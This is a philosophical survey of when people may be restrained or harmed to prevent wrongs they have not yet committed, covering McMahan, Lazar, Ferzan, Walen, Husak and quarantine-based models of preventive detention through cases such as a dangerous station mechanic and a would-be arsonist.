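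The main difference from 2006 is that McMahan puts more weight on what recruits commit themselves to. They usually swear an oath of obedience, and they know the army will punish them severely if they refuse to fight. McMahan knew an American colonel who was convinced the Iraq war was unjust but said he would fight in it to the best of his ability if the army sent him. A civilian might also obey a wrongful order, but a soldier has made his own obedience more likely.

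The Hama example is persuasive partly because the soldiers were serving a government that was already shooting protesters. McMahan thinks people who willingly serve notorious wrongdoers are culpable. It is harder to say whether the same conditions can make soldiers liable if they joined the army of a decent state and have done nothing wrong since.

### The Conscientious Driver

McMahan argues for this view with a case he calls the Conscientious Driver. A woman keeps her car in good condition and drives carefully. On her way to the cinema, a freak event she could not have anticipated sends the car out of control towards a pedestrian, who can save himself only by killing her. She is not to blame, but she chose to drive, knowing that driving carries a small risk of killing an innocent person. Since one of them has to die, McMahan thinks it is just for the pedestrian to kill her. He acknowledges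 that not everyone agrees.

He thinks the argument is stronger for soldiers in one respect. The driver risked killing someone by accident, whereas soldiers risk ending up in a war where they will intentionally kill people defending their country against aggression. But many soldiers are less responsible than the driver, because they join under pressure and she went out for her own pleasure.

The case supports liability without blame, but it doesn't show that liability can begin this early. The car is already speeding towards the pedestrian and the driver has no further choice to make, whereas a soldier, as McMahan notes, would still have to choose to fight. A closer comparison is a woman who is eating breakfast and will decide this evening to drive to the cinema. She bought her car years ago, knowing that cars sometimes kill people. Few people would think that the pedestrian could shoot her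 over breakfast, even if he knew that her car would otherwise kill him and had no other chance to save himself. McMahan could reply that she, unlike the soldier, has not sworn to act, but his argument would then depend on the oath, and the driver in the original case never took one.

Soldiers may also have better reasons than the driver for what they did. The driver did nothing wrong by going to the cinema but had no moral reason to go. Someone who joins an army to protect innocent people from attack does have a moral reason. McMahan holds that people do not become liable to defensive harm by acting with a positive moral justification, so it seems he should exempt such recruits.

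He replies that they were justified only in light of the evidence they had when they joined. Joining was not justified given what their government was in fact going to do, and he thinks only a justification based on the facts prevents liability. So on his view, someone who enlists to defend her country can later become liable to be killed because ministers she has never met have started to plot a war.

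McMahan expects some readers to find this hard to accept, since she may have made the same choices, for the same reasons, as a soldier on the other side who is ordered to attack her. He insists that her liability is not due to bad luck alone, because she took a foreseeable risk and would obey the order. This partly answers the objection, since she would be doing something wrong. But she hasn't done it yet, so the answer depends heavily on a prediction.

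### How much depends on prediction

McMahan says a high risk that someone will pose a wrongful threat in the future "seems insufficient" to make him liable now. The person must also have made a choice that foreseeably risked this outcome, and the danger must result from that choice. Suppose a corporal will poison his brother next spring over an inheritance. He chose to join the army, but that choice is not why he is dangerous, so it cannot make him liable to be stopped.

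The prediction still matters a great deal. If two soldiers enlisted on the same day for the same reasons, but one of them would refuse to fight in an unjust war, McMahan thinks only the other is liable. He is confident about soldiers in general because they have nearly always obeyed. If people came to believe that fighting in an unjust war was seriously wrong, and states made it easier to refuse, that confidence would no longer be reasonable. He accepts that a preventive attack might then be much harder to justify by appealing to liability.

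This makes the mechanic's case awkward for McMahan. Suppose that by Thursday the mechanic has only the disposition to kill. He still chose to spend eight months at an isolated station, knowing that people sometimes become violent over the winter, and the winter is what will make him violent. The danger can therefore be traced to a choice that foreseeably risked his becoming a threat. The reasoning McMahan applies to soldiers implies that the mechanic may already be liable.

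McMahan could reply that a recruit commits himself to fighting, whereas nobody commits himself to violence by signing a contract to repair generators. This difference is real, but if liability depends on such a commitment, responsibility for a raised risk is not enough. Otherwise, many ordinary choices could make people liable once someone had a reliable forecast of what they would do.

### Lazar's responsibility dilemma

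In *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010), a review of McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that McMahan's account has the same difficulty in wartime, because too many people are a little responsible for a threat. He gives the example of a gunsmith who legally sells a weapon to a man, not knowing that he will use it to attack his former boss. She is not to blame, but she chose to sell weapons, knowing it was risky. If the boss could save himself only by using her as a shield, McMahan's theory would seem to permit it.

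Lazar points out that many soldiers in a war contribute no more than she did. A large American aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but carries only sixty to eighty aircraft, and most of the crew support the people who fight. Civilians also contribute by paying taxes and voting, and a maths teacher may give a pupil the skills he later needs as a gunner. If a small contribution is enough to make a ship's cook liable to be killed, it should be enough for the teacher. If it is not enough, many soldiers on the unjust side are not liable either, and no army could find out which ones. McMahan must therefore permit attacks on far more civilians than most people could accept, or concede that nobody can fight a just war in practice.

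Lazar illustrates the danger to civilians with a country that has been unjustly attacked. It could win a conventional war in which 20,000 of its own people would die, none of whom are liable. Or it could win without losing anyone by destroying the enemy's economic and political institutions, which would kill 72,000 adults and 18,000 children. If the adults are all liable, their deaths do not count against the plan. The country then has only to weigh the 18,000 children against the 20,000 people it would save, and it should apparently choose the massacre.

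He also thinks McMahan's treatment of peacetime soldiers makes the inconsistency worse. If others may kill blameless soldiers who have not yet contributed to a threat, it is hard to see why they should spare civilians who have contributed to one and may be partly to blame.

Lazar objects to killing people who are only minimally responsible. His objection doesn't count against the liability of the enemy in the Paralysis Case, who is fully to blame for intending to murder you. McMahan has several replies.

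McMahan (2012), in *Individual Liability in War*, denies that ordinary work is a basis for liability at all. He argues that people are morally justified in having jobs, even though nearly every job contributes slightly to a state's ability to fight. Because economies depend on one another, counting such contributions would also make much of the world's population liable whenever a major power fought an unjust war. This is a good reply in the case of the maths teacher, who would be justified in teaching even if she knew that a war was coming, whereas a recruit who knew that her government would send her to fight unjustly would have a strong reason not to join. But the reply does not cover civilians who vote or campaign for an unjust war.

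McMahan has also tried to limit liability by requiring people to be responsible for the particular threat that harming them would avert. Otherwise, a man who attempted a murder last year might be liable to be killed today to save someone from an unrelated attack. However, this restriction does not protect taxpayers, because their money helps pay for the war that the other side is trying to stop.

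Another reply is that most civilians bear so little responsibility that killing them would violate narrow proportionality. Lazar answers that this is equally true of many soldiers. McMahan also holds that when someone has to die, a slight difference in responsibility can decide who it should be. If such a difference justifies killing a conscript, Lazar sees no reason why it would not also justify killing a civilian.

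McMahan has suggested that soldiers fighting a just war should accept extra risk to spare opponents who are less responsible. On his view, allied troops in the first Gulf War should have taken more risks to spare Iraqi conscripts than to spare the Republican Guard. Lazar replies that one cannot divide a death as one might a lesser injury. If ten soldiers each accept a 30 percent chance of being killed, about three of them will die so that people who are partly responsible for the threat can live.

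McMahan can distinguish many soldiers from civilians by what they are prepared to do. Even a soldier who never fires his weapon has gone armed into a war zone and would kill to stop the enemy from killing his comrades. He may be merely lucky that he never has to. Few teachers or taxpayers have made a similar commitment. This difference is a better basis for treating the two groups differently than the size of their contributions, though it applies less clearly to a ship's cook.

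McMahan has also argued that armies rarely help a just cause by killing civilians. Lazar disputes this, citing the political scientist Robert Pape, who found that seven of thirteen suicide-bombing campaigns between 1980 and 2003 won significant policy changes. Even if McMahan is right about most wars, this is a weak protection for civilians, who would lose it whenever killing them was effective.

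To avoid pacifism, McMahan needs to explain how an army could permissibly attack a group of soldiers when some of them are not liable. He imagines a pilot who is about to bomb an enemy force that is holding a few civilian hostages. The hostages' deaths would be a proportionate side effect. The enemy then dresses the hostages in uniform, so that the pilot can no longer tell them apart from the soldiers. McMahan thinks the pilot still does not intend to kill the hostages, since their deaths would not help him. McMahan would say the same about soldiers who are not liable because they would never have fought.

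Lazar finds this implausible when a soldier aims a rifle at a man's head and pulls the trigger. It would be strange to say that the death was unintended just because the man turned out not to be liable. His objection is less convincing in the case of the pilot, who drops a bomb on a crowd and would spare the hostages if he could.

McMahan can also say that intentionally killing people who are not liable is sometimes permissible. In *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, he points out that he wrote in 2005 that some wars seem morally justified even though they require attacks on innocent people. Lazar responds in *A Reply to McMahan* that until recently McMahan allowed this only to avert an unusual catastrophe, of a kind that justified wars do not typically aim to avert. The exception is even less useful in defending preventive war, where the harm to be averted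 may never happen. To justify killing soldiers on their bases in any but the most extreme cases, McMahan still has to show that most of them are liable.

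## The view that a culpable step toward the wrong is needed

In 2011, after giving up the imminence requirement, Ferzan set out a view on which liability requires a culpable state of mind and an act that carries it forward. On this view, the mechanic is liable by Thursday if he has hidden a knife to kill the doctor with, but not if he has only decided to kill her. Few of the soldiers McMahan discusses would be liable, because a recruit who joins a decent army has no plan to wrong anyone that enlisting could advance.

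### The gap between punishment and commitment

*Beyond Crime and Commitment* is about what a state may do with people who are sane and dangerous. The criminal law punishes people who are responsible for their actions, but only once they have committed a crime. Civil commitment lets the state confine people before they hurt anyone, but only if they are mentally ill, so neither applies to a sane man who is planning his first murder.

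Ferzan thinks states have responded by stretching both criminal law and civil commitment. Legislatures have criminalized early steps that courts would not count as attempts. Some American states also confine sex offenders who have finished their sentences on the ground that they have a mental abnormality, though the Supreme Court has never found a principled way to distinguish them from ordinary criminals.

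Ferzan (2014), in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, objects to the first of these solutions. A law against possessing something lets the police step in very early, but it also intrudes on people who own the thing for innocent reasons and people who would have changed their minds. She prefers a separate system of prevention, with its own account of when a person becomes liable to it.

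### What the person must have done

Ferzan builds that account on two cases of self-defence. In one, a man points a gun at you and says he is going to kill you. In the other, you are at the bottom of a well and your enemy pushes a fat man in after you. Unless you disintegrate the falling man with a ray gun, he will land on you, which will save his life but kill you.

You may be allowed to kill either the gunman or the falling man to save yourself, but for different reasons. The gunman has forfeited his right not to be killed. The falling man did not even choose to move, so he has forfeited no rights, and if you may kill him, it is only because nobody can fairly ask you to put his life before yours.

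Ferzan compares forfeiture to the way people change their rights by making promises or giving permission. Once the gunman has threatened you, he cannot complain that he might have missed or changed his mind, or that the police might have arrived in time. You still rely on a prediction when you shoot him, but his threat entitles you to rely on it, whereas someone who is only predicted to do wrong has given nobody that entitlement.

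She then applies this to the state, claiming that someone who cannot complain when his victim stops him cannot complain when the state does it either. She does not claim that the state is defending itself when it stops a murderer. What the state may do to him can still differ from what his victim may do, because the state has more resources and usually more time.

Ferzan sets two conditions for liability to what she calls preventive interference:

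1. The person intends to cause harm, or is willing to take an unjustified risk of causing it, and has no justification or excuse.
2. The person has done something in furtherance of that state of mind.

People other than would-be murderers can meet the first condition. Someone who drives to a pub intending to drive home drunk seems to meet both conditions before he has ordered anything. He may be liable to no more than having the landlord keep his car keys, which makes this result less alarming.

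Ferzan's reason for requiring an act is less clear. She often writes as if acting on the intention is what changes a person's rights. But when she lists the conditions, she says the state already seems to have good reason to intervene once someone has decided to do wrong. She adds the act "for legality purposes", because police who could interfere with people over intentions alone might abuse the power.

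If that is the only reason, Ferzan and McMahan hardly disagree about the moral question. The enemy in the second version of the Paralysis Case, who has decided to kill you and done nothing about it, would already have lost his right. Requiring an act would only restrict the police. The station leader could then, without wronging him, handcuff a mechanic who had merely made up his mind.

The comparison with promises suggests a better reason for requiring a culpable step. A man who privately resolves to give his sister his boat still owns it. He gives up his right to it by doing something, such as telling her or handing over the keys. Perhaps a man who privately resolves to kill someone likewise keeps his rights until he acts on the resolution.

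McMahan could reply that we have rules about gifts so that people don't lose their property by accident, and a murderer has no claim to similar protection. The doctor is in almost as much danger on the night before the mechanic hides the knife as on the night after. If the leader could be certain of the mechanic's intention, this reply would be hard to reject. In practice, she could hardly ever be certain of a decision he hadn't acted on, and a rule that let her act on her judgment of people's intentions would put everyone else on the station at risk of being harmed because she guessed wrong.

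Requiring an act protects people less than one might expect. Hiding a knife is incriminating, but many preparations look like ordinary shopping, so most of the protection has to come from requiring proof of what the person intended to do with the purchases.

### Why preparation may deserve little punishment

Ferzan and Larry Alexander, who devised the case of the jealous friend, think the criminal law is ill suited to preventing harm by people who have not yet acted. In *Danger* (Alexander and Ferzan 2012), they argue that current law punishes people who have not yet done anything culpable. This claim is surprising when applied to a man who has hidden a knife so that he can kill a colleague.

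Alexander and Ferzan (2011) give the reasons in their chapter *Risk and Inchoate Crimes*. Inchoate crimes are steps toward some further crime, such as conspiring to commit it. The chapter's first reason is that someone who intends a culpable act can still change his mind before he performs it. The mechanic has until July to change his mind about killing the doctor, and if he does, he will never have committed the act that would have made him a murderer.

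The chapter also points out that every intention about the future is conditional. The mechanic intends to kill the doctor, but presumably not if the station is on fire that night or if he learns that she is his half-sister. No one can know on Thursday what the circumstances will be in July. Some circumstances would affect how culpable the killing was, and it might even be justified if the doctor had gone berserk and was attacking the cook with an ice axe.

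Finally, people waver, and they hold their intentions for different lengths of time. It is hard to say whether someone who intended a murder for six months is more culpable than someone who intended it for an hour, or how culpable a man is if he decided to kill and changed his mind four times. Alexander concludes that punishment for inchoate crimes is better understood as prevention than as retribution.

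These are good reasons not to punish the mechanic as though he had killed the doctor, but they are less convincing as reasons to think he deserves no punishment. McMahan thinks that even deliberating about murder is blameworthy, and many people would say the same about months of plotting. But if the mechanic deserves only a little punishment, there is still a case for a separate system, because a short sentence might end well before the danger does.

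Ferzan says the preparer is liable because he resembles a culpable aggressor, but she and Alexander deny in their chapter that his preparations are culpable. Despite the apparent contradiction, the two claims are compatible if his state of mind is culpable. The gunman who has not yet fired could also change his mind. This counts against punishing him as a killer, but it does not oblige his victim to wait to see whether he fires.

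However, the gunman may have two seconds to change his mind, while the mechanic has several months, so the mechanic is much less likely to carry out his plan. Ferzan can say that the mechanic has no right to complain when others act on their prediction that he will, but that prediction must still be reliable enough to make the harm they do to him proportionate.

### Which restraints, and for how long

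Ferzan's example of what the state might do is the control orders that Britain introduced in 2005 for people suspected of involvement in terrorism. An order could restrict what a person owned, where he worked, whom he met and when he left the house. It could also take away his passport, allow searches of his home and require him to wear an electronic tag.

Ferzan does not recommend copying the British system, under which the Home Secretary needed only reasonable grounds for suspicion to impose many of these restrictions. Her scheme would require a finding that the person had a culpable state of mind, had acted on it and planned to complete the offence. She tentatively favours the criminal standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt. An agency would then supervise the person in ways designed to prevent that particular crime. If the mechanic were flown home, the agency could keep him away from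 the doctor, but his plan to kill her would not justify stopping him from gambling.

The agency would review the supervision at set times and end it once someone had shown that the illicit state of mind was gone. Punishment is different, because if the mechanic gives up his plan in May, he still deserves whatever he deserved for hiding a knife in February. Ferzan (2011), in *Inchoate Crimes at the Prevention/Punishment Divide*, argues that prevention can therefore take account of conditional, short-lived and abandoned intentions in a way the criminal law cannot.

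Suppose the mechanic means to kill the doctor only if she reports him for stealing morphine. To punish him, a court would have to decide how bad it is to intend a murder on a condition that may never arise. Someone who only wants to prevent the murder can instead ask how likely the doctor is to report him. The leader might be able to remove the condition by reporting the theft herself, and then there might be no reason left to restrain him.

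The length of the restraint is more troubling. Ferzan thinks that proportionality clearly favours prevention over punishment if the aim is to detain people before they hurt anyone. Punishment has to be proportionate to hiding a knife, while preventive restraint only has to be proportionate to the murder it is meant to prevent. If killing someone to stop him from committing murder could be proportionate, it is hard to see how several years of supervision could be excessive.

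So a stubborn man could spend much longer under supervision than he would have spent in prison, without ever touching his intended victim. The defence is that, unlike a prisoner serving a sentence, he can end the supervision by giving up the plan.

But he also has to convince somebody that he has given up the intention. The best evidence is that he had a good chance to act on it and didn't, and effective supervision removes such chances. If the police follow a man everywhere, he may behave well because he has changed or because he is being watched. The agency would probably have to relax the restrictions gradually and see what he did. That would put the person it was protecting at some risk, but if the agency accepted no risk, it would never release anyone.

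### Petrol for the village hall

Colin is furious with his parish council, which has refused him permission to open boarding kennels. The council meets next on 28 May.

| Date | What Colin does | Is he liable on Ferzan's conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May | He daydreams about burning down the village hall. | No |
| 6 May | He decides to do it on the 28th, with the council inside. | No |
| 9 May | He buys two cans of petrol for the fire. | Yes, from the moment he buys them |
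| 15 May | He cannot sleep and doubts that he can go through with it. | Probably |
| 20 May | He drops the plan for good and uses the petrol to mow his lawn. | No |

Colin becomes liable at the petrol station because of what he wants the petrol for. If he had bought the same cans on 1 May for his mower, he would become liable only when he did something further, such as putting the cans in his car on the 28th. Ferzan's 2014 conditions set no minimum size for the act, so looking up the time of the council meeting on 7 May might be enough, although it seems odd that a man's rights could depend on whether he had checked a website. Her earlier phrase about beginning a course of criminal conduct suggests that the act must be more substantial.

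If the police learn all this on 10 May, they may take the petrol and keep Colin away from the hall on the 28th. They may not lock him up for a year if those measures would protect the councillors about as well.

The events of 15 May are harder to classify. If Colin still means to start the fire and merely dreads it, he is as liable as he was before. If he is really reconsidering, he no longer intends to burn anyone, and one could argue that his liability lapses until he makes up his mind again. He might then lose and regain his rights several times in a night. It is more plausible that Colin, who keeps the petrol in his shed while he considers whether to kill seven people, is at least willing to take an unjustified risk with their lives. That would satisfy Ferzan's first condition, and he would stay liable until he gives up the plan.

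He does that on 20 May, and his liability ends then. If the police have been supervising him, they may not find out until their first review, say on 12 June. By then they will have spent about three weeks restraining a man who was no longer a danger to anyone. Whether they wrong him depends on whether liability is determined by the facts or by the evidence.

If Colin drops the plan only because the police have taken his petrol and are watching the hall, he may still intend to start the fire as soon as they lose interest. That would be a conditional intention rather than a change of heart, and he would remain liable.

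### People who have already committed a serious crime

Suppose the mechanic killed a colleague at another station fifteen years ago and served his sentence. By Thursday he has formed no plan to hurt the doctor, but people who know his record are worried. Under Ferzan's conditions he is no more liable than anyone else, because that killing was not a step toward a new one.

The law normally presumes that responsible people will obey it, even if they are predicted to offend. In *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, the legal philosopher Alec Walen (2011) argues that people can forfeit this presumption through crime, just as they can forfeit their liberty, and that losing it would be part of their punishment. The state could then detain a convicted murderer because he was dangerous, but not an equally dangerous person with a clean record.

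McMahan reaches a similar result by a different route. He argues that a man who has molested children and will quite probably do it again is liable to imprisonment to defend his potential victims. The man must have committed the earlier offence, because McMahan does not think a forecast alone is enough to make him liable.

This does not fit easily with McMahan's requirement that people be responsible for the particular threat that harming them would avert. The man is responsible for what he did to one child years ago, but that does not obviously make him responsible for the danger to another child now. Perhaps he helped to make himself dangerous, because each offence made the next one easier. That may be true of some repeat offenders, but a single killing fifteen years ago might be good evidence of a violent temper without having helped to cause it.

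Walen treats the loss of the presumption as something the offender deserves, so he does not need a causal link of this kind. But he does have to show that the offender deserves that much. A man who has murdered two people can plausibly no longer demand that others trust him, but it is much less plausible that a burglar should live under suspicion for thirty years. Walen accepts that proportionality has to limit this part of the punishment, as it limits the rest.

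His proposal would not help prevent a first murder. A mechanic with a clean record would keep the presumption in his favour even after copying the key and hiding the knife, unless the state made one of those acts a crime serious enough to forfeit it. Ferzan's account makes the mechanic liable to restraint from his first step toward the murder, but not a repeat offender who has no current plan. Someone who thinks both people should be liable could accept both accounts.

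### Morse's and Husak's objections

The legal scholar Stephen Morse defends the two-part system that Ferzan wants to add to. He calls it "desert/disease jurisprudence" in *The Morality of Preventive Restriction of Liberty*, a 2011 San Diego Law Review symposium to which Ferzan, Walen and Husak also contributed. Under this system, the state may confine responsible people when they deserve it, and dangerous people who are not responsible when disease explains the danger. If those are the only two grounds, the state may not confine a dangerous person who is responsible but has done nothing to deserve it. This gap follows from treating sane people as able to choose, so it is not a defect. Colin can still decide to leave the petrol in his shed, and a state that tags him on 10 May has not trusted him to make that decision.

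Ferzan would answer that Colin gave up this complaint when he bought the petrol. Nobody thinks a gunman's victim has to respect his autonomy by giving him time to reconsider, and Ferzan sees no difference in principle when the state is protecting the victim. She seems right about Colin's rights. But there are eighteen days until the meeting, and a constable could visit him, say that the police know about the petrol and ask what he thinks he is doing. If that would protect the councillors about as well as a tag, the tag is unnecessary. Even someone who accepts Ferzan's account therefore has reason to give people the chance to choose rightly when there is time.

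Douglas Husak, a philosopher of criminal law, doubts that prevention and punishment are as separate as Ferzan and Morse suppose. In *Lifting the Cloak* (2011), he agrees that existing systems of preventive detention flagrantly disregard legality and desert. But he thinks their critics rely on widely accepted doctrines of criminal theory that are not always well supported. If we revise those doctrines, he argues, it is hard to find a serious objection of principle to preventive detention that doesn't also apply to state punishment.

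His subtitle describes preventive detention "as punishment", and if that is right, Ferzan may not need a third category. The category could also be dangerous. The legal scholar Andrew Ashworth, whose argument Ferzan discusses at length, worries that a government can avoid the presumption of innocence by passing a law that imposes civil orders instead of criminal penalties.

Ferzan replies that nobody has a right to be punished, so Colin cannot insist that the state prosecute him instead of restraining him. She also sees no reason in principle why a preventive system could not give him the same legal safeguards as a criminal trial. She answers the idea that only a criminal court may decide whether someone is guilty by noting that American prosecutors can leave a securities fraud to the civil regulator, and that nobody objects to this.

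The comparison with fraud does not help her much, because a securities regulator cannot put anyone under house arrest. An official finding that Colin had planned to burn seven people alive would also look a lot like a conviction to his neighbours, even if the state called it something else.

Ferzan's better reply is that the restraint must end when the intention does. What Colin deserves for buying the petrol does not change if he drops his plan and uses the petrol in his mower, so a restraint that ends at that point cannot be meant to give him what he deserves. Whether a real system worked this way would depend on how readily officials believed people who said they had changed their minds. If Husak is right that the restraint would still be punishment, desert would have to limit it, and the state might have to release Colin while he still intended to start the fire.

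## The view that a person may be restrained without being liable

If the mechanic has only a disposition to kill, he does not meet Ferzan's conditions for liability on Thursday, and on McMahan's view a forecast would not make him liable either. The leader might still be justified in putting him on the plane. Health officials sometimes confine people who carry a dangerous infection, and few would say that the carriers have lost their right to move freely. The officials override that right as the lesser evil. On the fourth view, others may sometimes do the same to a person who is dangerous because of what he will choose to do.

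### The Future Killer Case

In his 2006 chapter, McMahan imagines that scientists have discovered a rare combination of genes that gives anyone who has it a greater than 99 percent chance of becoming a serial killer, even after the most effective psychiatric treatment and drugs. A couple bring in their five-year-old son for testing because he is morbidly fascinated by serial killers, torments animals, bullies his playmates and keeps a collection of animal bones. He has the genes but has committed no crime. The question is whether the state may lock him up for life.

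McMahan expects some people, perhaps many, to say reluctantly that the state may confine the boy if this is the least harmful way to protect everyone else. They would not want to call this punishment, even if they thought that the only purpose of punishment was to protect the public. They might prefer to say that the state was restraining someone dangerously insane, but McMahan supposes that the boy is fully rational and unusually clever, which makes him even more dangerous. He suggests that the confinement is better thought of as a lifelong quarantine.

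He thinks our reluctance to call this punishment reflects a moral difference. A state can justify imprisoning a murderer by what he did to make himself liable, but it can justify confining the boy only by the need to protect the people he would otherwise kill. So even if the state may confine the boy, it treats him unjustly, because it does him grave and lasting harm for other people's sake when he has done nothing to lose his rights.

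The boy has done something to the animals and to his playmates, but a five-year-old is barely responsible for such acts, and they are not steps toward a murder. The forecast would have been the same if he had been a gentle child with the same genes.

McMahan thinks the state may not kill the boy, even if killing him would be more likely than confinement to prevent the murders. He treats this as a matter of proportionality, though by the distinction he draws elsewhere it is one of necessity. He says killing the boy might be proportionate if it were the only effective way to stop him. A serial killer has several victims, so killing the boy could save more lives than it took. But because the boy is not liable, killing him would have to save substantially more than one life, and two or three might not be enough. There is also a small chance that the boy would never have killed anyone. If the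 state learned this while he was confined, it could release him and try to make amends, which it could not do if it had killed him.

Removing the mechanic is much easier to justify, since it would harm him much less. If he would become violent only under the pressures of the winter, he might not need to be in custody once he was home.

### From quarantine to preventive detention

Schoeman's *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (1981, first published in 1979) compares preventive detention with quarantine. Critics of civil preventive detention had argued that nobody could reliably predict dangerous behaviour, that the legal standards were vague and that detainees had too few safeguards. Detention also damages the privacy and sense of worth of people whom no court has found guilty.

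Schoeman set aside the legal and procedural questions and considered what would follow if there were a valid standard for measuring how much of a threat someone was. Officials could reassess detainees often and release them once they no longer posed a threat. Because the process would be civil, detainees would avoid the stigma of criminal detention. Such detention would be much like quarantine and would raise the same questions about how to treat an autonomous moral being. Schoeman did not recommend such a system, given the practical and legal problems.

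This is a good argument against anyone who accepts quarantine but thinks the state may never confine an innocent, rational adult. It is less helpful in the Future Killer Case. A patient with typhoid may recover and test negative, but the boy will have the same genes when he is forty, so it is unclear what reassessing him could show. His neighbours would probably still think worse of him, even though the hearing was a civil one.

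In *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2019) considers six arguments that preventive detention is always worse than quarantine in at least one respect, and rejects them all. He is writing about offenders who have already served all the punishment that could be justified. But he assumes that they are no more liable to detention than people in quarantine are, so much of what he says also applies to people who have never offended.

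Several of the arguments fail because quarantine can have the same faults as detention. People with HIV also face stigma, often moral stigma. Calling someone dangerous may make him more likely to offend, just as quarantining a healthy person with infected people may make him ill. Detention and tuberculosis both fall most heavily on disadvantaged people. The argument that detainees don't deserve to be confined also fails, since people in quarantine usually don't deserve it either. Douglas sees no good reason why health officials should be freer than judges to impose undeserved harm.

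### Quarantine without desert

Unlike many people who accept some preventive detention, the philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso do not believe that murderers deserve to suffer. In *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, Caruso argues that what people do ultimately results from factors beyond their control, such as prior causes or luck, so it is unfair to make them suffer merely because they have done wrong. As a test, he imagines an all-knowing judge in an afterlife, where rewards and punishments can no longer benefit anyone. If you think the judge should still treat murderers worse than nurses, you believe in the kind of desert that Caruso rejects.

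In an argument that Caruso adopts, Pereboom supposes that no criminal is responsible in the sense that desert requires. Many carriers of dangerous diseases are not responsible in any sense for having caught them. Yet it is sometimes permissible to quarantine these carriers, because people have a right to protect themselves and others. For similar reasons, it could be permissible to detain a dangerous criminal even if he deserves nothing.

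The comparison with quarantine also limits what the state may do. Just as a mild disease does not justify quarantine, a tendency to commit minor crimes might justify no more than monitoring. The state must try to rehabilitate the people it detains, as it must try to cure the people it quarantines. If it fails, it may not make their lives more miserable than safety requires. Caruso adds that quarantine is needed only when a public health system has failed in its main task of preventing disease, so he would do more to address causes of crime such as poverty, abuse and addiction.

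Pereboom and Caruso base the model on the right of self-defence and defence of others, rather than on the total good it would do. But this right may not cover restraining people who have done nothing. You may perhaps kill Ferzan's falling man to save your own life, but a state choosing between two of its citizens is not defending its own life. It needs another reason to favour the potential victim, and the obvious one is that being confined is less bad than being murdered. So the model still seems to need a lesser-evil justification for restraining a dangerous person who has done nothing.

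The model also seems to make past crimes matter only as evidence of dangerousness. If the state detains people because they are dangerous, not because they deserve it, it should release a murderer who has become harmless and lock up the boy with the genes. Caruso welcomes the first result but tries to avoid the second.

### Corrado and the protections of punishment

The legal scholar Michael Corrado shares Caruso's scepticism about free will and also rejects retribution, but he wants to keep a model of criminal justice that he traces to the Enlightenment reformer Cesare Beccaria. On this model, the state may use force only against people who have broken laws that their representatives made in advance, and only in proportion to the harmfulness of what they did. Caruso replies to several of Corrado's objections in *Retributivism, free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model*.

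Corrado argues that the quarantine model cannot avoid indefinite detention or pre-emptive detention (confining people before they have committed a crime). A prisoner with a fixed sentence knows when the state must release him, but someone detained as dangerous may never get out.

Caruso replies that one in seven American prisoners is already serving a life sentence or one that is effectively as long, in a system long committed to proportionate punishment. He would set a maximum of about twenty years and allow extensions only if the state could show that the prisoner was still a serious threat. Norway gave Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in 2011, a 21-year sentence, which it can extend by five years at a time. Since most offenders become less dangerous as they age, Caruso expects that far fewer people would die in prison under his model.

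This is a good reply on behalf of convicted offenders, but it offers less to the boy, whose confinement would begin at age five and might last into old age.

Caruso would prohibit pre-emptive detention of competent people in practically all real cases. His reasons are that screening people for violent tendencies may be invasive, the available methods are not especially reliable, and governments would probably misuse the power. He borrows from Jean Floud and Warren Young the idea that anyone who has not committed a crime is entitled to a presumption of harmlessness, much like the presumption of innocence. He also points out that many people who seem dangerous, such as a would-be school shooter who posts a video of his plans, have already broken the law or could be treated as if they had.

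Caruso allows an exception for a man who has involuntarily taken a drug that makes it virtually certain he will murder someone within a week. There is no antidote, and he is too strong for monitoring to work. Caruso and Corrado would both detain him until the drug wore off. Corrado's reason is that the drug may leave the man unable to respond to reasons, like some people the law already commits for mental illness.

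The boy is a harder case for Caruso because the boy is fully rational and the forecast about him is nearly certain. Caruso concedes that the presumption of harmlessness could be overcome in some hypothetical cases. Several of his reasons for the presumption, such as the unreliability of screening, would not apply if forecasts were accurate enough. Corrado therefore seems right that the model permits pre-emptive detention in principle. Someone who agrees with McMahan that the state may perhaps confine the boy might not see this as a flaw.

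Corrado's more damaging objection is that the analogy overlooks people's control over their actions. Health officials do not quarantine people with HIV when the threat of punishment is enough to make them avoid infecting others. A competent person with violent tendencies can also control what he does, so he is more like someone with HIV than someone who endangers people by breathing. Caruso agrees that control matters, but he thinks it matters because it allows officials to use less restrictive measures. He would allow quarantine for a carrier who refuses to take precautions, as the cook known as Typhoid Mary did when she would neither wash her hands nor change her job.

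By then, though, the cook has done something wrong that puts others at risk, and she may well be liable. The analogy with quarantine is most convincing for people who cannot control the danger they pose, and for people who could control it but have already refused. The boy can control the danger he poses and has not refused to do so.

Corrado also fears that officials with broad discretion to detain dangerous people would abuse it. Caruso answers that a commitment to proportionate punishment has not prevented abuse either, since the United States has 4.5 percent of the world's population and 25 percent of its prisoners. Proportionality has therefore been a weak limit on how long people spend in prison. But a rule that the state must wait for a crime gives people a way to stay out of prison, even where sentences are far too long.

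### How certain the justification must be

Caruso's argument against retributive punishment may also count against his own quarantine model. Because punishment does such severe harm, he thinks the moral case for it must meet a very high standard of credibility. He does not think retributivists can meet it while there is so much doubt about free will. Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, argues that the quarantine model should meet a similar standard, which she compares to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

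Caruso claims an exemption from the demand for near-certainty because detention under his model is not punishment and its harm is foreseen but not intended. Shaw agrees that it is not punishment, but thinks the severity of the harm matters more. A detainee could lose his freedom for decades, as well as his reputation and much of his family life. It would be strange to demand near-certainty from a retributivist who wants to impose a fine, but less from someone who wants to lock a person up for twenty years.

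She also doubts that the harm is unintended. Suppose Albert pays Brian to lock up Albert's rival Charlie for ten years. Brian might make the place as pleasant as possible and regret any distress Charlie feels, but he still intends to take away ten years of Charlie's liberty, which is itself a harm.

Shaw applies her standard to the justification for detaining someone, not to the probability that he will do harm. She thinks that if pressing a button carried a 10 percent risk of destroying the world, using force to stop people from pressing it could be justified beyond reasonable doubt. But a 99 percent forecast would not be enough if the research behind it was weak, or if there was serious doubt about whether the state may confine innocent people at all.

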